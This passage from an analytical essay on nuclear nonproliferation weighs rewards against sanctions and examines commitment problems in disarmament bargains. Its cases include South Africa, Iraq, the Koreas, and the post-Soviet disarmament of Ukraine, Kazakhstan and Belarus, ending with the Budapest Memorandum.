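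The two findings are compatible because they concern different concessions. Mattiacci and Jones count cases in which a state ended its weapons programme, even if it kept the know-how and the plants. Volpe wants the state never to have the plants. A government may readily promise not to build a bomb if it can keep its centrifuges, but keeping them also makes the promise less valuable to the sender.

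### States that never enter the data

Studies that look only at states with nuclear programmes miss the governments that considered one and decided against it. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that this makes sanctions look much less effective than they are. Since the late 1970s, American law has threatened sanctions against states that pursue nuclear weapons, and Washington has imposed them regularly. The threat deters leaders who depend on the United States for trade or protection from starting a programme. The regimes that do start are mostly inward-looking and have little to lose, so sanctions fail to stop them.

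Suppose ten governments want a bomb, and the threat of American sanctions deters the eight that would suffer badly from them. The other two go ahead and continue despite being sanctioned. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions would find no success in two attempts, although the threat prevented eight programmes.

Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and on the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. His MIT dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), allows for an exception. A threat can halt an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and underestimated the risk of sanctions when it started the programme. The dissertation's cases are Taiwan and Pakistan, and only Taiwan's programme stayed stopped.

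The argument explains why sanctions might be worth having even if they look useless in Petrovics's figures and in Reardon's two hostile states. How much of the decline in new programmes they caused is harder to settle, because other changes pushed in the same direction at roughly the same time. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) reviewed Miller's later book *Stopping the Bomb* in *Roundtable XI-9* and mostly found the case for sanctions convincing. But Julia Macdonald pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports of nuclear technology, appeared in the same decade as the sanctions laws. Andrew Coe thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union, which in Coe's view cooperated with Washington to keep the bomb from both sides' allies.

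Selection also distorts the record of rewards, in both directions. If sanctions deter the easy cases, senders who later offer rewards face the governments that threats did not deter, so rewards fail more often. Reardon adds that disputes between allies often end quietly and leave little for scholars to study, so the literature concentrates on North Korea and Iran. On the other hand, senders may make their best offers when a target already shows signs of wanting a deal. Reardon thinks that political changes inside Libya and South Korea, which Washington did little to cause, decided whether any American policy could work there. Rewards offered after such a change would be credited with its effects. Nobody has measured which of these biases is larger.

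Rewards might also add states to the data, because a government that sees another get a reactor by starting a weapons programme may start one in the hope of the same treatment. Economists call this moral hazard. Volpe considers the risk high. Reardon doubts that it matters much, because an imitator would have to be confident of a reward large enough to cover the cost and danger of a programme, and few states capable of starting one have done so. He concedes that finding no such imitation in three cases proves little. A proper test would have to include states without programmes, as Miller's study of sanctions did.

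### What the studies count as success

Some of the disagreement comes from how scholars code the cases. Reardon counts North Korea as a success because of the 1994 freeze, while Mehta considers it the greatest remaining failure. Petrovics's appendix codes North Korea as having one year of roll-back and three of expansion in 51 years. Mehta counts Iran's 2015 agreement as a successful reversal, but a scholar who began with the events of 2026 might classify it as a pause.

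Oddly, Petrovics's appendix records no roll-back for Ukraine, Kazakhstan or Belarus, although all three gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. The measure is based on enrichment and reprocessing plants, so it counts the closure of a small laboratory elsewhere but not the removal of an arsenal.

The quality of a reward is also hard to code. Petrovics records whether a policy was in force in a given year, which doesn't distinguish a promise kept on time from one kept late or not at all. CNAS (2019) points out that the United States repeatedly delayed benefits it had promised North Korea under the 1994 agreement, including an easing of sanctions. If late or partial delivery is common, the average effect these studies report may understate what reliable rewards would achieve.

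The conditions on which these authors take a position are as follows.

| Condition | Support | Doubt or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Some rewards help to freeze or end a programme | Reardon, Mehta; Petrovics for lasting cooperation | The link weakens when Petrovics compares each state only with itself |
| A new leader or a political shift in the target opens the way | Reardon, Mehta | None of these studies disputes it |
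| Sanctions rarely stop a hostile state's existing programme | Reardon, Miller | Mehta finds penalties useful alongside rewards |
| Offers work better with military force in the background | Mehta | Reardon finds that threats provoke adversaries; Petrovics links force to both roll-back and expansion |
| Economic aid is an effective reward | Mehta's earlier work, in the Belfer Center notice | Petrovics finds no effect |
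| Rewards must come before sensitive plants exist | Volpe | Mattiacci and Jones find that states with the technical capacity abandon weapons programmes more readily |
| Rewards tempt other states to start programmes | Volpe | Reardon thinks it unlikely |

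## Why governments doubt that rewards will be paid

A government that dismantles its weapons programme in return for a reward has little left to bargain with if the reward does not arrive. The compliance inequality represents this risk with p, the leaders' estimate of the chance that the sender will deliver, and takes p as given. In practice, p depends on whether the sender will still have a reason to deliver the reward once the programme is gone, and on who on the sender's side could block it.

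### A bargain that neither side can trust

In the earlier example, compliance left the target with 4 if the sender kept its word, and refusal left it with 1. Suppose that ending the programme is worth 10 to the sender, and that lifting sanctions and delivering the reward leaves it 4 worse off. The deal then makes the target 3 better off and the sender 6 better off. But once the target has scrapped its equipment, the sender keeps its 10 either way and is 4 better off if it breaks its word. If the sender delivers first, the target can take a reward worth 4 and keep a programme worth 6. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from the bargain but at least one cannot convincingly promise to do its part once the other has acted.

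No court can make a state pay a promised reward, as Drezner (1999) points out in *The trouble with carrots*, and states can rarely hand over a weapons programme and a reward at the same moment. They may also be unable to tell whether the other government has kept its promises. In August 1997 the United States accused Russia of breaking the nuclear test ban after instruments detected seismic activity in the Kara Sea. Russia denied it, but the United States maintained the accusation for several months, until outside experts concluded that a nuclear explosion could not have produced the readings.

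A sender may still deliver rewards because it fears what will happen if it stops. Spaniel (2019) models a state that can build nuclear weapons at some cost and a rival that can offer it concessions not to. Where neither the cost nor the threat of war would deter building, the rival offers concessions at once and the first state accepts. The deal lasts because the first state would build if the concessions ended. This only works if the target can still build, so a government that has shipped out all its equipment cannot punish a sender that stops delivering rewards. Keeping the equipment, however, gives the sender more reason to doubt the government's restraint.

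### Threats that compliance does not end

Most advice on coercion concerns how to make threats believable. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that threats must also be conditional, because even a believable threat fails unless the target is assured that it will be spared if it complies. American planners give such assurances little attention. By Pauly's count, the National Security Strategies that the White House published between 1987 and 2021 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

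Pauly argues that threats and assurances work against each other. A president who wants painful sanctions has to win votes in Congress and recruit allies, and each new supporter may bring its own demands and the power to block relief. A powerful sender can also hurt the target as easily after it complies as before. Even confession is risky, because a target that admits to one secret plant may convince the sender that there are others. Pauly therefore advises senders to attach separate punishments to separate demands, to keep control over anyone who might wreck the deal, and to show the target how much they already know, so that a confession reveals nothing new.

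Pauly classes lifting sanctions as ending a punishment rather than giving a reward, but the target has to trust the sender either way. The target may fear that sanctions will continue after it complies, or that they will be lifted and later reimposed. Pauly thinks the fear of getting no relief matters more than the fear of losing it later, which may be why Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2015 accepted deals that the United States could abandon and later did abandon.

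### South Africa

From the mid-1970s, foreign governments demanded both that South Africa join the NPT and that it end apartheid. In 1975 South Africa became the first target of American sanctions over proliferation. The Ford administration stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor and refused to refund South Africa's payment for the fuel.

In July 1977 Soviet satellites photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow alerted Washington, and the American ambassador warned South Africa of "the most serious consequences" if it continued. South Africa called off a planned "cold" test, one without a nuclear explosion, and pledged not to develop nuclear explosives, but its leaders did not intend to keep the pledge. Their embassy in Washington reported that American policy towards white-ruled southern Africa had a momentum of its own. Pauly reads this as a prediction that giving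 in would bring no relief. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy, recalled the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." By the end of 1979 South Africa had its first nuclear device.

Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop a nuclear programme by threats and finds that 15 won some concession, about twice the usual success rate for coercion. The 15 include South Africa's 1977 pledges, so the standard for success is low.

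President Reagan tried to separate the demand for majority rule in South Africa from the demand that it join the NPT. In May 1981 he let Foreign Minister Pik Botha understand that he was not pressing for majority rule. Botha still did not want to join the NPT, arguing that speculation about a South African bomb was itself a useful deterrent. The argument impressed Reagan, who eased the nuclear pressure as well, so the episode was not a fair test of whether separating the demands would have worked. It does suggest that fear of endless sanctions was not the only obstacle.

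Congress then put the two demands into one law, the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, which it passed over Reagan's veto. The act barred nuclear cooperation until South Africa joined the NPT. It also set five conditions for lifting its sanctions, including the release of political prisoners and the legalisation of opposition parties, but none concerned nuclear weapons. The same year, an American envoy told Botha that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform.

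By then sanctions were hurting South Africa's economy, which grew by about 1.6 percent a year between 1975 and 1991 while the population grew by 3 percent. In September 1985 a cabinet committee reviewed the nuclear programme and kept to the plan for seven bombs. Pauly's account of the meeting does not show whether ministers considered what joining the NPT would bring. Better evidence of motive comes from the embassy's reporting in 1977 and a 1987 letter in which the government told the IAEA that sanctions and boycotts threatened its basic requirements for joining. Much of the remaining evidence comes from officials who wrote after the programme ended and had an interest in showing that their defiance had been reasonable.

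F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, gave in to both demands. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the 1986 act's sanctions the same day. Pauly attributes the dismantling mainly to the end of apartheid and to white leaders' refusal to leave nuclear weapons to a Black majority government, and he does not claim it as a success for assurance. De Klerk's government admitted to the bombs only in March 1993 because it had watched inspectors at work in Iraq and feared the same treatment.

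### Iraq

Iraq is Pauly's strongest case, because Saddam Hussein recorded his meetings and American forces captured the tapes in 2003. In April 1991 the UN Security Council tied sanctions to Iraq's cooperation in giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Before the Gulf War, the country had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted, and in 1991 he ordered the banned weapons destroyed. But he did this secretly and admitted to inspectors only what he thought they already knew. One of his ministers, Tariq Aziz, believed that a full confession would give the United States a pretext to attack.

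In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread". In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of key sites, but the sanctions remained in place. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to frighten the Security Council into lifting the sanctions, then backed down.

In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials assumed that he would tell inspectors everything, so they packed weapons documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on a farm Kamil owned and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA judged in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean. But Iraq's new admissions revealed more work on biological weapons than the UN had suspected, and Western governments concluded at the time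 that Iraq was good at deceiving them.

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright confirmed Saddam's long-held suspicion in March 1997, when she said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998, Congress made the removal of Saddam's government American policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose the latter.

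The tapes are hard to dismiss, since Saddam was not speaking for an outside audience. But they also help explain American distrust. Iraq had lied for four years, and each admission gave Washington grounds to suspect that it was hiding more. Iraq also had some reason to fear the inspectors. According to Drezner, the United States used intelligence from the inspections to plan its 1998 air strikes on Iraq. By then a more believable assurance would hardly have helped, because no ruler would give up weapons if the result was his own overthrow.

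### Who can stop the payment

Elections are the most obvious threat to a sender's promise, because a new leader may not feel bound by a predecessor's bargain. The standard example is the American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Credibility is Dangerously Low*, a 2019 commentary, groups it with withdrawals from climate, trade and missile agreements, and argues that foreign governments now doubt American rewards more than American threats. The climate and trade agreements are weak evidence for this because they were not rewards to an adversary, but they show how freely one president can drop another's commitments.

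Legislatures can also block a promised reward. Congress underfunded the fuel oil that the Clinton administration had promised North Korea, and deliveries often ran late. In 2017 it restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. Drezner, however, thinks divided government makes democracies more trustworthy, because a leader who needs others' consent cannot easily go back on a deal. Historically, states whose constitutions constrained the ruler found it easier to borrow. The two views are compatible if the legislature has approved the promise. In 2019 Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, asked that any new agreement to lift sanctions take the form of an act of Congress.

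A similar danger arises when a sender's allies want more than the sender does. Pauly gives the example of Fort William Henry in 1757, where a French general agreed terms with a British garrison and let it retreat. His Native American allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder and had no part in the terms, attacked the retreating column. With Iraq in the 1990s, the sender itself was the obstacle. In the Security Council, France and Russia were willing to lift sanctions in stages, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

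A sender may also add demands after the target has complied, and the reward can make this easier. Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, and its sugar industry came to depend on American buyers. When the agreement came up for renewal, Washington used this dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. Later events can also lead a sender to withhold a reward. In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own frozen money. Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel before Iran had drawn on the money, and Washington pressed Qatar, which held the money, to freeze it again.

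### Why adversaries seldom trade rewards

Drezner argues that rewards are scarce partly because a sender has to deliver a reward that works but never has to carry out a threat that works. A sender that expects either to succeed will therefore choose the threat. Adversaries have a further reason to avoid rewards, since they expect more disputes and anything one side gives may strengthen the other in the next one. In the late 1980s American officials held back large-scale aid to the Soviet Union partly because they feared that an economic recovery would restart the Cold War.

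The target makes the same calculation from its own side. An adversary resists threats because conceding now may give the sender leverage later, whereas an ally worries mostly about what it would lose immediately. Drezner therefore predicts that senders will threaten adversaries first and offer a reward only after the threats have failed.

The two Koreas illustrate this. In 1975 South Korea asked for $1.5 billion in American loans for conventional arms. Washington could have offered the loans in exchange for an end to the nuclear programme, but it refused them and threatened to withhold loans and guarantees worth 3.4 percent of South Korea's national income. Within months Seoul cancelled its purchase of a reprocessing plant. Drezner estimates that in 1994 sanctions by Japan and South Korea alone would have cost North Korea about 4.5 percent of its income, but North Korea did not give in. After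 a year and a half of threats, Washington offered it a reward.

Drezner also examined 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to win concessions by offering or withholding economic and military aid. The United States offered rewards in 68 of them and used threats in the other 123. It offered rewards in 59 percent of the attempts involving democracies but only 27 percent of those involving other governments. The offers failed 13 percent of the time with democracies and 34 percent with other governments, so most succeeded even with non-democracies. Drezner attributes these differences to the openness of democracies and the difficulty their leaders have in breaking promises. However, most democracies in those years were also friends of the United States, and the controls Drezner names do not include alliance.

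### Early deals and late ones

Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*, ask when during a weapons programme two distrustful states can reach a deal. In their earlier model, from *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), one state can invest in a nuclear weapons programme, and the other sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly. Without a deal, the second state watches until a bomb seems imminent, then attacks. The programme advances at random times, and the second state discovers those advances at random times, so the first state sometimes gets its bomb by surprise.

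In Bas and Coe's 2018 paper, a deal is possible only if the two sides would otherwise end up in a conflict that both want to avoid. Avoiding it gives them something to gain from an agreement, and the threat of it gives the state with the programme a reason to keep its word. If the other state would tolerate a bomb, cheating would carry no penalty. Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other state believes the programme is close to success. The threat of sanctions is enough to enforce an early deal, while a late one relies on the threat of immediate conflict and must still be more generous.

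Some invented numbers show how a gap can open in the middle. A deal holds if the reward and the punishment for cheating together exceed what the state would gain by cheating.

| Stage of the programme | Gain from cheating | Punishment the watcher would carry out | Reward needed | Most the watcher would pay | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 3 (sanctions) | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Middle | 8 | 3 (sanctions) | 5 | 3 | No |
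| Late | 13 | 10 (war) | 3 | 6 | Yes |

In the middle stage, sanctions can no longer outweigh the programme's value, but the state watching the programme would still rather wait than fight, because it will not accept a loss of 5 to remove a danger that seems years away.

Bas and Coe tested their predictions against past deals over nuclear programmes and found support, but the record is short. Pauly's list of attempts to stop a programme by threats has only 21 entries, and dividing the deals among them by stage leaves few in each. The stage assigned to a programme also depends on what the watching government believed, which can be badly wrong. The United States learned only after the 1991 war how far Iraq's programme had advanced.

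Volpe advises offering rewards to end a programme before any sensitive plant exists. This fits Bas and Coe's account of early deals, but they disagree about later ones. In *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), Volpe argues that a state bargains best when it first acquires enrichment or reprocessing technology. Each further step towards a bomb makes its promise to stop harder to believe, so it has to do more to reassure the other side and gets less in return. Bas and Coe instead expect the reward to grow as the programme advances. Iran's 2015 deal shows how hard it is to settle this from cases. Volpe sees an advanced state that made large concessions at the outset for modest rewards, but the terms look generous if American acceptance of Iranian enrichment counts as part of the reward. The two accounts are easier to reconcile on enforcement, because a state may keep a promise that nobody believes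 if it expects to be attacked for breaking it.

### Holding out for a better offer

A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and continue its programme. In the table, it would turn down 2 now in the hope of getting as much as 6 later. If other governments are watching, every generous late deal also gives them a reason to wait.

One reply is that a state may be attacked while it waits for a better offer. Suppose it can take a reward of 2 now or expects 5 later, and puts its chance of getting that far without an attack at 60 percent. Waiting is then worth 3, so it holds out. At 30 percent, waiting is worth 1.5, so it takes the 2, even before counting the damage an attack would do. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, only two years after Saddam Hussein had told his scientists to explore building a nuclear weapon.

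Few targets would believe a sender that vowed never to reward an advanced programme, because once a bomb is near, paying may be the cheapest choice left. In 1994 the commander of American forces in Korea estimated that a war would cost all sides more than $1 trillion and kill 80,000 to 100,000 American soldiers. The reward for North Korea came to about $5 billion, much of it from Japan and South Korea. When the time comes, a sender will want to break a vow never to pay, just as it will want to break a promise to pay.

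A larger early offer is the more promising answer. In Spaniel's model, the rival immediately offers concessions that match what the programme is worth, so states do not hold out. Drezner's account suggests why such early offers are rare between enemies: governments threaten first and offer rewards only after the threats have failed, which gives the programme more time to grow.

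## Money, dismantlement aid and security assurances in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving some 30,000 warheads scattered over several new countries. *With Courage and Persistence*, published by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, ranks the three as the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers then. None of them was hostile to Washington, and American officials were discussing payment with them within a year of the breakup. By the end of 1996 they had no warheads left.

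### What the three states held

Tactical weapons were for the battlefield. START I, the arms reduction treaty Washington and Moscow signed in July 1991, covered strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers that could strike the United States. The weapons counts below come from *The Trilateral Process* (2011) by Steven Pifer, who took part in the talks with Ukraine as an American diplomat. The spending figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* and cover the programme through which the United States paid for dismantling.

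| State | Strategic missiles and bombers, 1991 | Strategic warheads | Joined the NPT | Last warheads left | US dismantling aid spent by May 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 176 missiles, 44 bombers | About 1,900 | December 1994 | May 1996 | $585 million |
| Kazakhstan | 104 missiles, 40 bombers | Up to 1,040 on missiles, plus the bombers' cruise missiles | February 1994 | April 1995 | $154 million |
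| Belarus | 81 mobile missiles | 81 | 1993 | November 1996 | $68 million |

Ukraine could not fire its missiles because only the Russian president had the codes that unlocked the launch system. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, shared a spoken code with the general commanding the missiles in Ukraine, who was supposed to refuse any Russian order that came without it. Mariana Budjeryn, whose *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) is the fullest history of Ukraine's disarmament, calls this a procedural veto that depended on one general's loyalty. She defends the description in her reply to Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025), in *The Disintegration of the USSR*, a forum on the book. Ukrainian soldiers guarded the warheads, as American officials learned to their surprise in late 1993, but the Russians had removed the firing devices from those in storage.

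To keep the arsenal, Ukraine would have had to build an industry to sustain it. Soon after independence, senior missile officers spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials reviewing what that would take. The warheads would last 10 to 15 years. They needed regular supplies of tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion but decays, and Ukraine had no test site to check that ageing warheads still worked. It also could not enrich uranium or separate plutonium to make new warheads. The industry would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. In the compliance inequality, V was modest and falling. Kyiv never published the review, and Pifer suspects that it did not want to weaken its bargaining position.

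NTI's *Risky Business* quotes Budjeryn's judgement that Ukraine regarded the nuclear weapons "above all, as an asset". Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, had pledged in 1990 that the country would be non-nuclear, largely because of the 1986 Chornobyl reactor disaster. The dispute with Washington and Moscow was mostly about what Ukraine would receive for giving up the weapons, and about the timing.

### The tactical warheads go first, without payment

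In December 1991 Ukraine agreed to send its tactical warheads, about 2,500 by the White House's count, to Russia by the following July, and asked for nothing in return. In March 1992 Kravchuk announced that he had halted the shipments because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the warheads. Secretary of State James Baker implied that American aid depended on the transfers. According to Pifer and colleagues, Russian officials warned that weapons still in Ukraine might "be destroyed at their current locations". Within a month Moscow had agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling, and shipments resumed.

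Kravchuk did not control how fast the tactical warheads left. On a visit to Washington in May, he told reporters that about half of them had gone. The next day he said that all of them had, except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine had now given up more than half of its total warheads without receiving any money for the uranium in them, and it spent the next two years asking for payment.

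### Lisbon, and a long quarrel over terms

On 23 May 1992, in Lisbon, the four former Soviet states with strategic nuclear weapons signed a protocol that made them parties to START I. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible time", and their leaders pledged in separate letters to eliminate every nuclear weapon on their territory within seven years. Ukraine gained recognition as a successor to the Soviet Union, a status Moscow has not granted it in any other legal document.

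Russia's parliament then made START I conditional on all three joining the NPT. This gave Ukraine leverage, since Washington badly wanted the treaty in force. Ukrainian officials demanded security promises to replace whatever protection the weapons gave, the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads, money for destroying missiles and silos, and a say in how and where they were destroyed.

Much of the argument was about whether Ukraine owned the weapons, because an owner could charge for them. The NPT has no category for a state that owns nuclear weapons temporarily, and Russia refused to discuss one. The Rada claimed ownership anyway in July 1993, by 226 votes to 15. In September Kravchuk and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, met at Massandra in Crimea and announced a settlement under which Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel. The settlement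 collapsed almost at once. Kravchuk's critics said he had given up too much, and one of his advisers reportedly struck the word "all" from the agreement. In November the Rada ratified START I on terms that nobody else could accept, including one that required Ukraine to eliminate only 42 percent of its warheads.

American policy also contributed to the delay. For two years Washington talked to Kyiv about little except warheads, which Pifer thinks may have raised their value as a bargaining chip. Washington also withheld dismantling aid until the Rada had ratified everything. In June 1993 it relaxed this rule and offered aid once Ukraine began taking warheads off missiles. That summer Ukraine started on 20 of its older missiles. These were near the end of their service life, so Ukraine gave up little, but the two sides had begun to trade concessions. Ukraine also took nearly a year to sign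 the agreement on dismantling, which held up the first $135 million, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

### Warheads for reactor fuel

After Massandra, American officials joined the talks directly and used President Clinton's January 1994 trip to Moscow as a deadline. On the night of 12 January, in Kyiv, Clinton had to persuade Kravchuk, who was having second thoughts, to go ahead. Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January.

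Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling, with Ukrainian observers present. Russia agreed to take the highly enriched uranium out of them, dilute it and return an equivalent amount of low-enriched uranium as reactor fuel, less the cost of conversion. The United States promised at least $175 million for dismantling missiles, bombers and silos. Security assurances would follow once Ukraine had joined the NPT.

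Ukraine promised to send its last warhead by 1 June 1996 but would not announce the date because it feared the Rada's reaction. Russia promised to pay for the uranium in the tactical warheads by cancelling Ukrainian debt for natural gas, but did not want to publish this because it feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. American negotiators put both promises into private letters between the presidents. Russian and Ukrainian officials met in February and agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million, although Ukraine would probably never have paid much of that debt.

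At the same meeting the two sides agreed monthly schedules for warheads and fuel, so that deliveries ran in parallel.

| Date | Ukraine's step | What Ukraine received |
|---|---|---|
| By May 1992 | Sends its tactical warheads to Russia | Nothing until the 1994 debt write-off |
| March–April 1994 | Sends the first 60 strategic warheads | The first fuel rods |
| By November 1994 | Due to have sent at least 200 warheads and disarmed its newest missiles | Due to have received fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium |
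| December 1994 | Joins the NPT | Written security assurances |
| May 1996 | Sends the last warheads | Settlement of a last dispute over the debt write-off |
| October 2001 | Destroys its last missile silo | American money and equipment for the work |

Exchanging warheads for fuel in small instalments limited what either side could lose. If Russia had kept the first 60 warheads and sent no fuel, Ukraine would have lost about 3 percent of its strategic warheads and could have stopped the trains. There were delays and complaints, and a disagreement over debt in May 1996 nearly held up the final shipment, but the last two trains left on 31 May, a day before the secret deadline.

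Stalling brought Ukraine more money but did much less to improve the security assurances. The Massandra agreement had already offered fuel in exchange for the strategic warheads, and the 1994 deal added the debt write-off and a minimum amount of American aid. Pifer writes that the wording of the assurances in January 1994 was not very different from what American officials had described to Ukraine in late 1992.

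### The uranium purchase behind the fuel

Russia's atomic energy ministry had to start making fuel rods at once but was short of cash. The solution came from a separate deal, signed in February 1993, for Russia to dilute 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads and sell the product to the United States as power-station fuel. This agreement, nicknamed "megatons to megawatts", ran until 2013.

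Washington advanced Russia $60 million to start the deliveries to Ukraine and counted the sum against future payments for uranium it had already agreed to buy, so the extra cost was small. The purchase also gave Washington influence over Moscow. American officials had told the Russians soon after signing that the agreement could not go ahead until Ukraine got a fair return on uranium from warheads based on its territory.

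### Who got the Nunn-Lugar money

Congress created the dismantling programme in November 1991, when it let the Defense Department spend $400 million of its own funds on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The programme is usually called Nunn-Lugar, after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Pentagon hired American companies to supply cranes, cutting tools, incinerators, fuel and technical help, rather than giving the recipient governments cash.

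How the aid was spent depended largely on the weapons each country had. By May 2003, about $447 million of Ukraine's $585 million had gone to eliminating missiles, silos and bombers, and another $55 million to converting arms factories to civilian work. Kazakhstan's largest item was $59 million for eliminating strategic weapons. Belarus spent only $3 million on this because its missiles were mobile and could go back to Russia. Most of the rest of its aid went to cleaning up former bases, converting factories and controlling exports.

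GAO reported in 1994 that the United States planned to cover more than 70 percent of Ukraine's dismantling costs. It judged the aid crucial in both Ukraine and Kazakhstan, but Russia could have met its START I limits without it.

The money came slowly. By June 1994, three months after the first strategic warheads left Ukraine, the Pentagon had paid out only about $50 million for all four countries. The first Bush administration had shown little interest in the programme, legal agreements with each government took up to two years, and contracting took even longer. According to the Congressional Research Service, permission to spend $329 million had lapsed by the end of 1994.

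Congress also withdrew some kinds of help. The Clinton administration had argued that housing for discharged officers and environmental work at old bases would help persuade the three governments to disarm. Congress allowed both in its 1994 defence legislation, then banned the housing in the 1996 act and the environmental work in the 1997 act. Most of the large items, however, could not be taken back once delivered. Ukraine burned the fuel in its power stations, Russia cancelled the debt, and American contractors demolished the silos.

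### Kazakhstan sells its uranium, and Belarus loses its aid

Kazakhstan and Belarus bargained much less than Ukraine. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, followed Ukraine's line in early 1992 but had returned to a non-nuclear position by May. Robin Möser, in the forum on Budjeryn's book, thinks one of its most important points is that each government's willingness to disarm depended heavily on its relations with Russia. Ukraine, which was in dispute with Moscow over Crimea, the Black Sea Fleet, its border and its gas debts, took the hardest line.

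In the Trilateral Statement, the three presidents recognised that Kazakhstan and Belarus should also be compensated for the uranium in their warheads, although both had cooperated early and neither had taken part in the negotiations.

Kazakhstan also had about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, separate from the warheads, at a metals plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. It was left over from a Soviet project to make submarine fuel and was enough for about 24 bombs at 25 kilograms each. Kazakhstan told the United States about the uranium and agreed to sell it for money and goods. In November 1994, in an operation code-named Project Sapphire, American aircraft flew it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. This was a very simple form of nonproliferation reward because the uranium left Kazakhstan for good, so neither government had to trust the other's future conduct over it.

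Belarus joined the NPT in 1993 and had sent 45 of its 81 missiles to Russia by the end of 1994. Alexander Lukashenko, who became president that year, suspended the withdrawal for a time in protest at NATO's expansion plans, but the last missiles left in November 1996. Early in 1997 the Clinton administration stopped Nunn-Lugar aid to Belarus because of its human rights record. The 1991 law had included respect for human rights among the conditions for aid, but Washington enforced that condition only after the missiles had gone. Belarus had already received $68.4 million of the $68.8 million planned, and it got almost nothing more.

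### The Budapest Memorandum

On 5 December 1994, at a European security summit in Budapest, Ukraine joined the NPT, and the United States, Russia and Britain signed a memorandum of security assurances for it. They signed matching documents for Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, had voted 301 to 8 to join the NPT, but the text it approved described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. Russia refused to accept that, and the dispute almost prevented the ceremony. American diplomats proposed that Ukraine attach a note stating that it was joining as a non-nuclear state, and the parties agreed on the wording only hours before the signing.

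The three powers made six commitments to Ukraine:

- to respect its independence and existing borders;
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
- not to use economic pressure to override its sovereign rights;
- to seek immediate Security Council action if it suffered aggression, or a threat of aggression, involving nuclear weapons;
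- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies;
- to consult if a question arose about any of these commitments.

The security assurances contained almost nothing new. Baker had feared that a special promise to Ukraine would bring requests from every other former Soviet state, so his officials collected promises that the United States had already made to all members of the NPT and all signatories of the 1975 Helsinki accords on European security. In July 1993 Ukraine proposed a treaty with guarantees. American officials strongly objected, because a treaty would have to go to the Senate. They insisted on the word "assurance", since "guarantee" suggested the kind of commitment the United States gives its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both, so before the January 1994 signing the American delegation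 read a statement into the record that the word meant "assurance" wherever it appeared. The Ukrainian and Russian delegations agreed.

Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, calls a promise not to use or threaten nuclear weapons a negative assurance, and a promise of help against them a positive one. The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine strong negative assurances but only a weak positive one. No signatory promised to defend Ukraine, and the only promise of help was to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if Ukraine faced aggression with nuclear weapons.

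Governments had done little to learn whether security assurances worked. Knopf called assurances perhaps the least studied way that states try to influence one another, and knew of only one earlier paper that had tested NPT-related assurances against evidence. Petrovics's later estimate for limited defence agreements was too uncertain to settle whether they worked.

### 2014 and 2022

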